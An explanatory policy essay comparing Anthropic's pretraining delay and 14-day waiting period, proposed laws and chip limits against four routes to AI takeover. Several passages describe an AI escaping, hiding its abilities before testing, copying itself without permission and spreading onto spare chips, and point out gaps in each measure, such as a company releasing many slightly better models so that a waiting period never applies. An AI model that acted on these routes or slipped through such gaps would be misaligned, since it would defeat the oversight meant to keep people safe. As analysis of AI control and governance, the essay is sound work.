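On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Including forecasts in the threshold is sensible, because a company that waited for proof of runaway self-improvement might have only weeks left to respond. But the declaration didn't stop Anthropic from using AI in its research.

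### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

In September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed laws to bring this about and described what Anthropic was already doing.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round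 of pretraining and needed its chips for later stages anyway. Another replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, expects the delay to make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the group's forecasting model delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably this small because other research continues, giving the model Anthropic trains in January six more weeks of discoveries to use. At METR's latest estimate of the pace of progress, three days adds about 2% to ability.

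Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making future models more capable. For legislation, Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

Amodei uses "recursive self-improvement" for a wide range of activities. At one end, AI writes code to filter training data, as it has for years. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", each AI builds the next without people taking part in the process or understanding it. A waiting period restricts all capabilities research with the newest model for a fixed time, while research with older models can continue, so no one has to decide which of these activities are acceptable.

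Lifland gives these median estimates of how much a wait would delay two milestones:

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Both rows assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the takeoff. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant 10% better, a company could release ten models, each 9% better than the last, and end up with one 2.4 times as capable without having to wait.

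If companies couldn't exploit that gap, a wait would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the AI worked. The rule would also matter more as progress sped up. At the present pace, a 14-day-old model is about 8% less capable than a new one. If ability doubled every half month, a 14-day-old model would be about half as capable as a new one.

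### Which routes each measure covers

The table compares these measures with the four routes to takeover. It also includes the limit on chips that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

| Measure | Self-improvement | Spare hardware | Copying | Superhuman when trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ban on self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | Partly | Yes | On paper |
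| Beijing red line on copying and improvement | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Company thresholds for AI research | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Slows it | No | No | Slightly delays it |
| Limit on chips | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Only if it needs many chips |

*Self-improvement.* A narrow ban would fully cover self-improvement if lawmakers could define it, and the broader Act covers it through the first precursor trait. The Beijing red line doesn't cover self-improvement that people have approved. The company thresholds mostly call for precautions while the research continues, and Anthropic's wait slows the loop without stopping it. A limit on chips would make the loop much weaker, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments. They could still improve software on the chips they had.

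Moving an AI onto a million spare chips involves no AI research, so a narrow ban, the company thresholds and Anthropic's measures don't restrict it. The Beijing red line would forbid an AI from spreading to other machines by itself, but would let its owner install it there. The Act might make the AI illegal but would leave the chips in place, and a long pause could let more of them build up. A limit on chips would remove the surplus.

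*Copying.* Karnofsky's AIs could do an entry-level researcher's job, so they would reach at least Anthropic's lower threshold, but the required precautions don't limit how many copies a company runs. Under Anthropic's wait, a million copies of a new model could start work on the first day on anything except capabilities research, and a narrow ban would also allow this. The Beijing red line applies when AIs copy themselves without permission, which might not happen until late in Karnofsky's story. Under the Act, even one such AI would be illegal. A limit on chips would directly restrict how many copies could run.

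*Superhuman when trained.* If people design the algorithm and ordinary training makes the AI superhuman, neither a narrow ban nor the Beijing red line on self-improvement applies. The Act bans the resulting AI, but officials would have to recognise the danger before training finished, and Byrnes expects the work to look like a niche interest until very late. Company thresholds would help if the developer tested the new model before it could escape or hide its abilities. Anthropic's training delay would postpone such a model slightly, but the 14-day wait starts only after training ends.

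### Limits on chips

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to monitor all large collections of advanced chips. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring. Human and AI researchers both need these chips, so the restrictions would still work if takeover didn't depend on self-improvement.

Byrnes objects that limits on computing power fail if a dangerous AI needs very little of it. Eight H100s could finish the training run he imagines in about a month at full speed, and under this proposal nobody would monitor them. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. If Byrnes is right that a correct theory of the brain's cortex would be enough to build a dangerous AI, that ban would have to cover some neuroscience too.

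A limit on chips could still help if somebody trained Byrnes's AI, because the AI would find fewer unguarded chips to spread to. It might have to take over with a handful of copies instead of millions.

Lifland favours a less drastic version, a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research. The cap would slow research led by people as well as by AI. He prefers it to Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Ideally, he would pause AI research while the United States negotiated a slowdown with China, since he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is much shorter than that. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

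### The case for narrow rules

The best argument for narrow rules is that self-improvement may be the most likely and fastest route to takeover, so a law can still be useful even if it doesn't cover other routes. AI systems seem to be gaining the ability to do AI research before the ability to take over, and Christiano's main short-term worry is the automation of AI development.

Slowing recursive self-improvement would also slow the other routes to a fast takeover, since AI-led research makes copies cheaper to run and might find a far more efficient algorithm. It would keep leads over rivals small and give defenders more time. Even if people would eventually have built the same dangerous AI without self-improvement, the delay might prevent a takeover.

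Narrow rules may also be easier to pass. As an invented example, suppose a narrow law would remove 40% of the risk and has a 30% chance of passing, while a broad one would remove 80% but has a 5% chance. The narrow law then removes 12% of the risk on average and the broad one 4%. The broad law could still be the better choice if a narrow one would convince people that they had dealt with the problem. The case for the narrow law would be stronger if it set up inspectors and reporting rules that a later, broader law could use.

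Either law would need inspectors, because AI research done by AI looks much like other programming. Amodei wants every frontier company to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators could check whether a company was using its newest model for research during the waiting period, but they wouldn't help against a small group outside those companies, working with a few chips on an algorithm that hardly anyone took seriously.
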